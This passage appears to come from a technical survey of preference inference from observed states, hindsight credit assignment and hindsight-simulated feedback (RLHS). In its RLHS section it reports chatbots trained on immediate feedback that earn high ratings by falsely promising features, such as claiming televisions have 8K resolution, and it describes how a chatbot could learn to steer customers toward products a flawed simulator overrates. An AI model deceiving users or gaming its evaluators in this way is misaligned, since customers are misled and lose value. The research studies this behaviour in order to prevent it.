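Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for small grid worlds, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They assume that Alice acted for $T$ steps, from state $s_{-T}$ to the state the robot observes, $s_0$. Her reward in each state is $\theta^{\top} f(s)$, where $f(s)$ is a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and the weights $\theta$ express how much she likes or dislikes each one. She usually picks the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when the differences are small.

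The probability of the observed state is a sum over every past that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

With four actions and ten steps, there are more than a million action sequences from each starting state. RLSP uses dynamic programming to avoid listing them. It works through the steps in order and keeps only running totals for each state, combined over all the paths that lead there.

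RLSP then adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed state more probable. If every action has a certain result, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) - F(s_{-T})\right]$$

The average is over pasts that end in $s_0$, weighted by their probability under the current $\theta$. The first term counts the features along such a past. The second, $F(s_{-T})$, is the expected count if Alice started again from the same state and acted according to the current $\theta$.

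Because a broken vase stays broken, every past that ends with an intact vase has a broken-vase count of zero. If $\theta$ ignores vases, fresh runs from the same start might leave the vase broken for 2.4 steps on average. The difference is −2.4, so RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases. The simulated Alice then breaks the vase less often, so the next correction is smaller.

The inferred reward usually favours leaving everything as it is, so Shah and colleagues added it to the reward that the robot's instructions specified. They compared RLSP with following the instructions alone and with two general penalties. One discourages any change to the features, and the other discourages making states unreachable. There were five main tests:

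- Vase: the robot has to avoid a vase on its way to a door.
- Train: a toy train moves along a track, and the robot must not step on it.
- Apples: the robot has no instructions, but there are two apples in a basket near some trees.
- Batteries: the robot's instructions are to reach a door, but Alice also wants it to replace the train's battery.
- Distant vase: the vase is in the robot's way but was never near Alice's route.

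| Method | Vase | Train | Apples | Batteries | Distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for any change | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Penalty for unreachable states | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Only RLSP could infer that Alice wanted something done, but it sometimes succeeded without inferring her goals correctly. In the battery test, one battery was gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted a working train and that she disliked batteries. It is almost impossible to tell from that state which explanation is right, and either one leads the robot to put the battery in the train.

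### Sampling pasts with learned models

RLSP needs the exact rules of the environment, hand-written features and few enough states to enumerate. Lindner and colleagues removed these requirements in Deep RLSP. A neural network learns the features, and a backward policy and a backward model generate a sample of pasts instead of the full sum. The method repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the current estimate of the person's reward.
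2. Run that policy and train the backward policy on the results.
3. Simulate backward from the observed state and add up the features along the way.
4. Run the policy forward from the earliest imagined state, for the same number of steps, and add up the features again.
5. Change the reward weights in proportion to the backward count minus the forward count.

The backward policy needs retraining with every new estimate of the reward because the simulated person's behaviour changes with it. The method uses its current estimate of the person's goals to simulate the past, then uses the simulated past to improve the estimate. This follows the gradient above when the models are exact, but with learned models the estimate and the simulated past could be consistent and both be wrong.

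Errors compound in a backward rollout, so Deep RLSP begins with very short rollouts and lengthens them as training proceeds. It also corrects imagined transitions in a simulator and adds them to the policy's training data. This keeps the policy from learning impossible moves, but the backward feature count still comes from the uncorrected states.

### Did the simulated past help?

Lindner and colleagues took single states from expert policies for simulated robots and tested whether Deep RLSP could learn the same behaviour. They compared it with a method that ignores the past and simply rewards the agent for being in states whose features resemble those of the observed state. The scores below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds:

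| Task, given one state | Deep RLSP (standard error) | Resemblance only (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah running backward | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) |
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 303 (299) | 6 (2) |

On the running task, the method that did not simulate a past scored more than twice as high as the one that did, probably because HalfCheetah's state includes its velocity. A state from the middle of a fast run records the speed, so an agent has to run to resemble it.

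Deep RLSP did better on the pendulum, but the standard error is almost as large as the average. Since none of the three scores can be negative, one run must have scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. The imitation method GAIL scored 1,000, the maximum. Lindner and colleagues also needed expert data to train their models for the pendulum, so Deep RLSP had more information about the expert than the single state.

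"Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past" also tested Deep RLSP on states from policies that made HalfCheetah balance or jump. No reward function was available to score these skills, so the researchers judged by eye that the robot had learned them. Watching the robot jump doesn't show whether Deep RLSP correctly inferred what the original robot did before the observed state.

Success at a task does not prove that the simulated past was right, or even that the agent needed one. Every state in a short rollout is close to the observed state, so rewarding the features of those states is hard to distinguish from rewarding resemblance to the observed state. Lindner and colleagues found good inverse models hard to train and kept their rollouts to at most ten steps, so their experiments provide little evidence about goals that only a longer past would reveal.

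### How the vase can mislead

Even a perfect simulation of the past would leave the inference dependent on assumptions about Alice. The earlier figures show how much they matter:

| Situation | Intact if she doesn't care | Intact if she cares | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice crossed the room once, past the vase | 20% | 95% | 83% |
| Her route went nowhere near the vase | 100% | 100% | 50% |
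| Her starting point is unknown, and half the possible routes pass the vase | 60% | 97.5% | 62% |
| She passed the vase, but a housemate replaces nine out of ten broken vases | 92% | 99.5% | 52% |

How much RLSP learns from the same vase can depend on the starting distribution. In the distant-vase test, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP Alice's true starting position. It correctly inferred that she would never have gone near the vase, so it learned nothing about whether she cared about it, and broke it. When they treated every starting state as equally likely, RLSP included routes that passed the vase and learned to avoid it. In the ordinary vase test, the same change weakened the evidence because it added routes on which Alice could not have broken anything.

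The assumed number of steps, $T$, has a similar effect. If $T$ is too small, Alice has had little opportunity to reveal her goals. If $T$ is too large, RLSP still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it, but it can miss tasks she wants done. Two apples in a basket after a few steps suggest that she wants apples, while two after 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares about them, because she could have picked many more.

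RLSP also assumes that Alice is nearly rational. If we find the vase broken, the original figures give only a 6 per cent probability that she cared about it (0.05 / 0.85). But if she is clumsy and has a 40 per cent chance of breaking a vase she cares about, that probability rises to 33 per cent. The robot can't tell from one broken vase whether Alice is clumsy or indifferent, so if its model of her mistakes is wrong, it will also misjudge her goals.

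RLSP's assumption of a single actor fails in the housemate example. There, the intact vase is mostly evidence of what the housemate wants, but RLSP would attribute it to Alice's preferences.

Working out who caused a change is difficult in itself. *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which two simulated people do household tasks and the solver has to decide, for example, who turned on the laundry. One method learned a policy for each suspect from past behaviour and simulated both forward from the evidence so far. Human participants did better than both this method and GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The simulation method had access to the exact rules of the household, so its learned policies were probably the weak point. It did particularly badly in homes that were not in its training data.

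Features limit which explanations the robot can consider. RLSP gave carpets a small positive weight in the vase test because the routes that avoided the vase usually crossed carpets. If the feature list had omitted broken vases, a liking for carpets might have been the best available explanation for Alice's detour. Deep RLSP learns its features, so it needs no list, but a network trained to summarise whole scenes could leave out a small vase.

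The inference also needs a correct model of what can happen without Alice. RLSP gave no weight to the toy train's position because the train moves by itself. An intact vase is informative only because breaking it is irreversible. If a learned backward model wrongly generates pasts in which a broken vase becomes whole, an indifferent Alice could easily have left an intact one, so the intact vase is much weaker evidence about her goals.

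Finally, people may want things that people did not cause. Shah and colleagues point out that we want oxygen in the atmosphere, but RLSP could not infer this because humans did not put it there.

### Explaining how people read a scene

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also simulates backward from a single state, but to explain human judgements. In one task, viewers see a picture of someone in a grid with three gems and guess which gem the person is heading for. The person may have started anywhere and is still on the way. RLSP, by contrast, assumes that the observed state is the last one. If Alice has put the vase on the floor while she wipes the table, RLSP may infer that she wants it on the floor.

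For each possible goal $g$, the method estimates the probability of seeing the person in state $x$:

$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\text{paths through } x} \frac{p(\text{path} \mid g)}{\text{length of path}}$$

The division reflects the assumption that the picture is equally likely to show any moment of the journey. Bayes' rule then turns these figures into a probability for each goal. Paths can have any length, so there is no $T$ to choose.

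Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger's earlier model, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, also explained such judgements as reconstructions of what someone did. According to Chandra and colleagues, that model simulated complete journeys and discarded those that did not fit the evidence, which took more than 300,000 journeys per goal in a 7 × 7 grid. Chandra and colleagues' method starts at the observed state, so every path fits. It extends each path backward one step at a time and tosses a weighted coin to decide when to stop. A second simulation continues from the observed state to the goal.

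The method weights each path to correct for how it chooses predecessors. Suppose a person in one neighbouring cell would step into $x$ with probability 0.8 and a person in another with probability 0.2. If the method proposes each cell half the time, it multiplies the weight of the first path by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and that of the second by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The forward model of the person's behaviour thus corrects the proportions of the backward proposals, so the proposals don't have to be realistic. Deep RLSP lacks this correction, so errors in its backward policy directly affect the inferred goals.

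Chandra and colleagues report good results with ten samples per goal, 30,000 times fewer than earlier researchers used, though the earlier number may have been far more than necessary. In the simplest grid, the old method with only ten samples was off by 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.026 for the new one. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, as they usually do, the old method would need about six times as many samples to match the new one. The new method's advantage was much greater in a task where someone had started to spell a word with letter blocks and left before finishing. The old method's error there was 0.985, compared with 0.358 for the new one, and the old method sometimes found no fitting past in 1,000 attempts.

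Each of the three main experiments had 200 participants, and the model's answers correlated strongly with theirs. This supports the method as an account of how people judge, but it doesn't show that the judgements match what happened. If both sets of answers assume efficient routes, both will be wrong about someone who wandered. The main experiments also used known rules of movement. The only task for which Chandra and colleagues trained a network to reverse the physics was a cart balancing a pole, and they collected no human judgements for it.

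In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues tested what people do when they expect someone to read their traces. Participants planned a route to a fridge and back for a character who would drop crumbs on the return journey. Those whose character was stealing a snack chose return routes about two tiles longer than those whose character was simply fetching one, and often wandered around the kitchen to avoid leaving crumbs in an incriminating place. Other participants then tried to identify the culprit from the crumbs. They were less certain when they knew the suspects might be deceptive, although Teo and colleagues note other possible explanations. A person who knows that a household robot infers preferences from the state of a room could mislead it in the same way.

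### Looking for more evidence

Some researchers have recently tried to reduce the ambiguity by observing more than the arrangement of a room. In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary photograph doesn't settle what recently happened, but that heat and skin oils can show what somebody touched. They recorded 100 scenes with ordinary, thermal and ultraviolet cameras. In each, a person did something such as sit on a chair or spill a liquid, and the cameras kept recording for up to three minutes as the traces faded. They found that inferring the event from the combined images was difficult but feasible. A warm handprint on the vase would show that Alice had recently held it, but not whether she was protecting it or about to throw it away.

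In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead ask the person to change the scene deliberately. The person moves an object while the robot's planned motion stays the same, so only the object's new position can explain the edit. Their system, FERRET, combines these edits with ordinary corrections to the robot's movements and can learn preferences that the corrections alone do not reveal. If Alice moves the vase out of the robot's path, the robot has a record of what she did and doesn't have to simulate a past to infer it.

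## Judging actions once an outcome is known or simulated

A complete record of an agent's actions and the outcome doesn't show which actions mattered. If a robot reaches the dock after a hundred moves, most of those moves may have made no difference. Many learning methods give recent actions more credit than earlier ones. Hindsight methods use the outcome to assign credit. If successful attempts usually began with a certain action, that action probably helped.

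### Comparing an action with its outcome

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) trained a model, $h(a \mid s, z)$, to give the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it went on to earn the return $z$. Like an inverse dynamics model, it infers an action, but from an outcome that may come many steps later. They trained it as an ordinary classifier, with the recorded action as the correct label.

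The agent already knows which action it took, so it doesn't need $h$ to recover it. It needs $h$ to work out the action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the agent's usual mixture of actions:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, z)}\right) z\right]$$

The average is over attempts in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $\pi/h$ is the overall probability of the return $z$ divided by its probability after action $a$. If the action makes no difference to the return, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero.

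Suppose the robot comes to a fork and turns left or right equally often. A left turn gets it to the dock nine times out of ten, for a return of 1, and a right turn only once in ten. On the other trips, its battery runs out and the return is 0. Nine out of ten successful trips therefore began with a left turn, so $h$ is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. With $\pi$ at 0.5, the weights are:

| $h$ | Weight | In the example |
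|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | A turn that makes no difference |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | A left turn that led to the dock |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | The same left turn, if the model underestimates $h$ |
| 0.1 | −4 | A right turn that led to the dock |

Left turns succeed 90 per cent of the time, so their average weighted return is 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.4. This is correct because turning left is worth 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the robot's usual mixture of turns. For right turns the average is 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. If a poorly trained model gives 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, the estimates shrink to 0.15 and −0.025. The robot would still learn to turn left, but more slowly.

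Errors in $h$ change the weight most when $h$ is small. In this example the weight cannot exceed 0.5 but has no lower limit. If the model returns 0.05 instead of 0.1, the weight falls from −4 to −9. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses how hard this ratio is to estimate in practice and proposes a more stable method.

Like a backward model, $h$ depends on the policy. If the robot starts turning left 80 per cent of the time, the correct $h$ for left rises from 0.9 to 0.97, and a model trained on the earlier trips would give left turns too little credit.

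A second version of the method uses a later state as the outcome instead of the return. It multiplies the reward in that state by $h/\pi$, so one trip can update the estimates for every action. A successful trip counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times for turning left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times for turning right, whichever way the robot turned. Half of all trips succeed, so the estimates average 0.9 and 0.1, which are the correct values.

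Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small problems, averaging over 100 runs:

- Shortcut. The agent can walk along a chain of states to a goal or jump there directly. The state version learned to take the shortcut sooner than a standard method, and its advantage estimates were more accurate when the agent rarely tried the shortcut.
- Delayed effect. The first choice determines the final reward, but random rewards come in between. The state version coped best with this noise. The return version did no better than the standard method, because it had to learn how the noise was distributed.
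- Ambiguous bandit. Two actions usually lead to different states with overlapping rewards. Both versions improved on the standard method, but when the agent couldn't tell the states apart, only the return version did.

These problems are far simpler than the robot tasks in earlier sections, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems for later work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed how to learn $h$ efficiently from limited data as an open question.

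### Too much detail in the outcome

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) identified a weakness in the state version. Suppose an agent can pick up a key at the start of a corridor, collects apples along the way, and needs the key to open a door to a treasure at the end. The key doesn't affect the apples, but the state records whether the agent has it. If the agent has the key when it reaches an apple, the state shows that it picked the key up, so $h$ is 1. If it picks up the key half the time, $h/\pi$ is 1/0.5 = 2, and picking up the key gets credit for the apple.

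These false credits cancel out over many attempts, because attempts without the key give the opposite credit. Until then, they add noise that hides the signal from the treasure. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, this version is no better than REINFORCE, a basic method that credits every action with all the rewards that follow.

Their own method, COCOA, conditions on the reward instead of the state:

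$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

Here $u$ describes the reward the agent received. Agents find apples equally often with and without the key, so $p(a \mid s, u)$ is 0.5 and the key gets no credit for them. Only agents with the key get the treasure, so the coefficient for the treasure is 1.

In a test with 100 steps between key and door, Meulemans and colleagues first gave each method the exact probabilities. COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while both versions of hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned faster than the alternatives when neural networks had to estimate the probabilities. Its advantage with exact probabilities shows that the choice of outcome matters, not just how well a model estimates the probabilities.

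COCOA can fail if the description of the reward is too coarse. When an apple was worth as much as the treasure, the version that used only the size of the reward performed noticeably worse, but a version that learned features of the rewarding object still did well. If every state has a unique reward, COCOA has the same problem as the state version. It also learns only from recent attempts that earned rewards, which can leave it with little data. Meulemans and colleagues suggest calculating the coefficients from a forward model, which could learn from older data too.

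### How luck can look like skill

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes credit assignment as separating skill from luck. A simple game shows how hindsight can confuse the two. A player can either take 0.6 now or guess the result of a coin toss before it happens, winning 1 if the guess is right.

The player has to guess without knowing how the coin will land, so either guess wins 1 half the time. Entering the game is therefore worth 0.5, and the player should take the 0.6. Planning separately for each outcome overestimates the value of entering, because each plan can use the guess that matches its outcome. Each plan then wins 1, so the average is 1 and entering looks better than taking 0.6.

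Hindsight optimization, a planning technique, makes this mistake systematically. The planner draws several possible futures, with every random event fixed in advance, finds the best plan for each, and averages the results. The average can never be too low, because a plan made for a known future does at least as well there as a plan that has to work for all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a R(a, \text{coin})\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R(a, \text{coin})\right]$$

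In the game, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. The two sides are equal if the same action is best in every future, so the technique can work well where chance affects the size of the reward but not which action is best. The correction is to require the same action in all futures that the agent can't yet tell apart. This makes planning harder because the planner can no longer solve each future separately.

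Hindsight experience replay helps an agent learn more from failed attempts. As Harutyunyan and colleagues describe it, the agent can treat the state where an attempt ended as if it had been the goal, and learn from the attempt as a success. This is sound if moves never fail, but it can introduce a bias if moves have random results.

Suppose a robot crossing a patch of ice reaches the dock 20 per cent of the time and ends up in a ditch otherwise. In 100 attempts to reach the dock, it succeeds 20 times and fails 80 times. It then adds a copy of each attempt to its data, with the goal changed to the place the robot reached. The copies add 20 successes for the dock and 80 for the ditch. The robot now has 40 successes in 120 attempts for the dock, or 33 per cent. If it trained on the copies alone, crossing the ice would appear to reach the dock every time.

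The bias arises because the outcome determines which goal each copy receives. If the robot instead stores all 100 crossings as attempts to reach the dock, the estimate returns to 20 per cent. Reweighting the copies could also restore the right proportions, but this requires knowing how often each action leads to each place.

Policies conditioned on high returns can make the same mistake. Pignatelli and colleagues describe upside-down reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions were taken in episodes that met a "command", such as a return of 1 within ten steps. It then acts by giving itself a command for a high return. In the coin game, every player who earned 1 had entered, so an agent commanded to earn 1 will always enter and will earn 0.5 on average.

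One correction is to label each attempt with the average return of all attempts that made the same choice. Entering is then labelled 0.5 and the highest available command is 0.6, so the agent takes the sure payment. This is difficult in longer tasks, because the agent must separate its choices from chance events before deciding which attempts to average.

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid acting on $h$ directly and use it only to assign credit. In the coin game, half of all winners guessed heads, so an agent that guesses heads half the time gives a winning guess a weight of zero. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists credit for every action that causes an outcome as a desirable property, and finds that COCOA lacks it. The winning guess would be an example, since it caused the win but gets no credit. Zero is still the right weight for an agent deciding how to guess next time.

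The decision to enter the game is harder to judge. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the return version is unbiased if every action could have produced every return. The coin game violates this assumption, because only players who take the payment earn 0.6. Meulemans and colleagues report that the return version is biased in many relevant environments, even with an exact $h$.

For example, suppose an agent takes the payment half the time and enters half the time. A return of 0.6 always comes from taking the payment, so $h$ is 1, the weight is 0.5 and the estimated advantage of taking the payment is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A return of 1 always comes from entering, which wins half the time, so the estimated advantage of entering is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The correct advantages are +0.05 for taking the payment and −0.05 for entering. The agent begins to take the payment more often, but the weight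 for that action then shrinks. When the agent takes the payment about 55 per cent of the time, both estimates are 0.27 and learning stops, although the best policy is to take it every time.

*GraphHCA* (2026), a method for agents built on language models, calculates the hindsight ratio without training $h$. If $\Phi(s)$ is the chance of eventual success from state $s$, and an action always leads to the same next state $s'$, then

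$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

An action that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 gets a ratio of 1.8, as in the fork example. The formula assumes that actions have deterministic results. In the coin game, a correct guess moves the player from a state with a 0.5 chance of winning to one where the win is certain, so the formula would give the guess a ratio of 2, although the correct ratio is 1.

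As a remedy, Mesnard and colleagues propose using only hindsight information that is independent of the action. Their agent compares its return with the return it would expect given certain later events. If those events included the return itself, the expected and actual returns would always match, and no action would get any credit. But the agent can safely take into account how the coin landed, because its guess doesn't affect the coin. They train the agent to extract information that helps predict the return but doesn't reveal the action, and give conditions under which the resulting estimates are unbiased.

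### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

People also judge actions before they know the outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators rate a language model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If someone asks a chatbot which television to buy and rates the chatbot right after the conversation, the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. The chatbot can raise that expectation by giving better advice or by making false promises.

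Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose letting evaluators see what happens next before they give a rating. Real consequences would be slow to arrive and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A customer, real or simulated, talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer decides what to buy, or buys nothing.
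3. A world model, here a language model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome says which of two chatbots gave the better service.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

An evaluator with partial hindsight receives only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the chosen product meets the customer's requirement. This is closer to real life than oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator receives all the information, including facts about the products the customer didn't choose.

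Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot has the price and eight features of three options, though some features may be unspecified. The customer has one firm requirement and must ask about it. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 and the customer pays $1,860 for another suitable one, the utility is 0.77.

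The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as customer, evaluator and world model. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used several training methods. PPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then trains the chatbot to score highly with it, while DPO trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

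| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Chatbots trained on immediate feedback earned almost perfect ratings, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it. A third training method, SimPO, gave a similar utility of 0.16 with partial hindsight. Oracle hindsight aligned satisfaction and utility. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same contrast between immediate feedback and hindsight.

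The effects also carried over to other tests. The original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 on a set of hallucination benchmarks, where higher is better. The average was 0.43 after training on the shopping task with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on the same task with hindsight.

A language model played both the customer and the evaluator in these experiments, so Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on people. They recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigned half to a chatbot trained with immediate feedback and half to one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something also decided whether to keep it.

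| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so immediate feedback could not have distinguished the two chatbots. The study is convincing on this point because the outcomes came from the true product details rather than the world model. But the requirements were assigned, the purchases were imaginary, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The study also left out the original, untrained chatbot, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the benefit of hindsight and how much from the harm of immediate feedback.

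A separate study compared the simulated evaluator, a language model, with people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each compared two chatbots, and the model's choice matched the majority's every time. Its purchasing decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Agreement in all ten scenarios is encouraging but would not be very surprising even if the true agreement rate were 75 per cent.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

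Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate world model, as long as that model has no access to the conversation, because the chatbot then can't influence it to predict a good outcome. With immediate feedback, the chatbot can directly influence the evaluator's prediction.

This argument is sound for random errors. Suppose the world model is wrong about 10 per cent of products, and that honest advice leads customers to suitable products while dishonest advice leads them to unsuitable ones. The evaluator then hears that the product is suitable 90 per cent of the time after honest advice and 10 per cent of the time after dishonest advice. That gap is 80 percentage points instead of 100, so training still favours honest advice, but with a weaker signal.

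Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the world model treats every television with an unspecified resolution as 8K, a chatbot earns good ratings whenever it recommends one. The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't change this error, but its advice determines which television the customer buys. Training can therefore teach the chatbot to steer customers towards products that the world model overrates.

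Using the chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12 with PPO, which supports the claim that a weaker simulator can still help. However, the outcome in these tasks is whether a product has a certain feature, which is much easier to get right than whether a course will lead to a job. The simulator may also share the chatbot's factual mistakes, and hindsight won't correct the ones they share. If training changed the simulator along with the chatbot, the two could come to agree without becoming more accurate, so a fixed copy would be safer.

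Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to those of an evaluator who sees the whole future. After $N$ steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. It covers only the part of the future that the evaluator doesn't see. It excludes errors in the world model's simulation, and those errors may grow as the simulation gets longer.

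An accurate outcome can also leave out information needed to judge an action. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and lost some value, with a utility of 0.81. A customer who learns only that the racks are adjustable has no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight would reveal that the cheaper dishwasher also had them, but people rarely learn that much about the options they turned down.

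### Recorded, simulated and inferred outcomes

How much a hindsight judgement can be trusted depends partly on where the outcome came from:

| Outcome | Source | What it adds to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A real attempt | The luck of that one attempt |
| Simulated | A forward model started from a known state | The model's mistakes, as well as luck if there is only one simulation |
| Inferred | A judgement based on indirect evidence | Mistakes in the judgement, which also depends on how common each outcome is |

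*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded outcomes to judge actions. Its method, TRIAL, trains language models that complete tasks over many turns, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. After each attempt, a frozen copy of the model scores every response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the response's real consequence added.

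For each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at a time, TRIAL calculates the change in log probability:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{history, consequence})}{\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{history})}$$

Training reinforces a token if the consequence makes it more likely and discourages it if the consequence makes it less likely. TRIAL also gives more weight to turns where the probabilities changed more. For example, three equally long turns with average changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

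Zheng and colleagues added this signal to GRPO, a standard method that compares complete attempts at the same task. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate in the online shop rose from 56.4 to 75.2 per cent. TRIAL beat GRPO alone in all eight combinations of model, environment and measure, and in six of the eight it had the best or joint best score among the six methods compared. A version that weighted all turns equally did worse than TRIAL on all four measures tested, so the benefit came partly from how TRIAL divides the signal between turns.

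The ratio resembles $h/\pi$, but the language model hasn't been trained to estimate $h$. The ratio measures how much the model's probability for an action changes when the consequence is added to the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues caution that its size doesn't measure how much a turn caused the final reward. If the agent clicks on a red shirt and the next page describes a red shirt, the words "red shirt" probably become more likely just because they are now in the prompt. The prompt also includes only the immediate consequence, so a sensible search that happened to return poor results may look like a mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, makes the general point about a similar method that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

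One way to judge an action is to return to the moment of decision and try a different one. This is usually impossible in the real world, but a world model can store its internal state and reload it later. *Rollback* uses this to train a robot. It returns to an intermediate point in a real attempt and simulates alternative actions from there. Because it has a record of the earlier state, it doesn't need a backward model to infer it, and all the error comes from simulating forward.

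For each action, the system calculates the share of simulated continuations that succeed, then compares actions that start from the same point. In a tabletop curling game, for example, the robot's real second push brought a stone into the target area. A gentler simulated push from the same point left the stone short, which suggests that the strength of the second push mattered.

Simulating each action only once would often mislead. If one action succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, one trial of each makes the worse action look better 16 per cent of the time and produces a tie 48 per cent. In a task where the robot pulled blocks from a tower, training on averages over several continuations gave a success rate of 69.3 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for training on single continuations.

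*Rollback* also did better than a method that used the same world model for forward simulation only, together with a learned value model:

| Task | Forward simulation | *Rollback* | *Rollback* with a fixed world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out blocks | 58.7% | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 28.9% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Tabletop curling | 52.6% | 64.4% | Not compared here |

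These results come from a physical robot, so they don't depend on whether the simulations were accurate. The last column shows the results when the team stopped correcting the world model with new real attempts. On ball tossing, this removed the whole advantage over forward simulation.

The researchers also measured the world model's errors by replaying recorded curling actions and comparing the predicted images with the real ones. The average pixel error rose from 12.5 in the first quarter of a replay to 23.7 in the last without corrections, and from 10.5 to 14.5 with them. The corrected model had trained on these same attempts, so it would probably do worse on new ones. In one replay, the uncorrected model moved a stone that had actually stopped in the centre of the target, an error that could change which action appears to win.

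*Rollback* also relies on an inferred outcome, because a reward model judges from the simulated images whether the robot succeeded. The reward model produced no false positives in 40 simulated replays of failed block-pulling attempts, but these came from only eight real attempts and repeated the robot's own actions. The search favours branches that the reward model has scored as successes, so it is more likely than a replay to find false positives.

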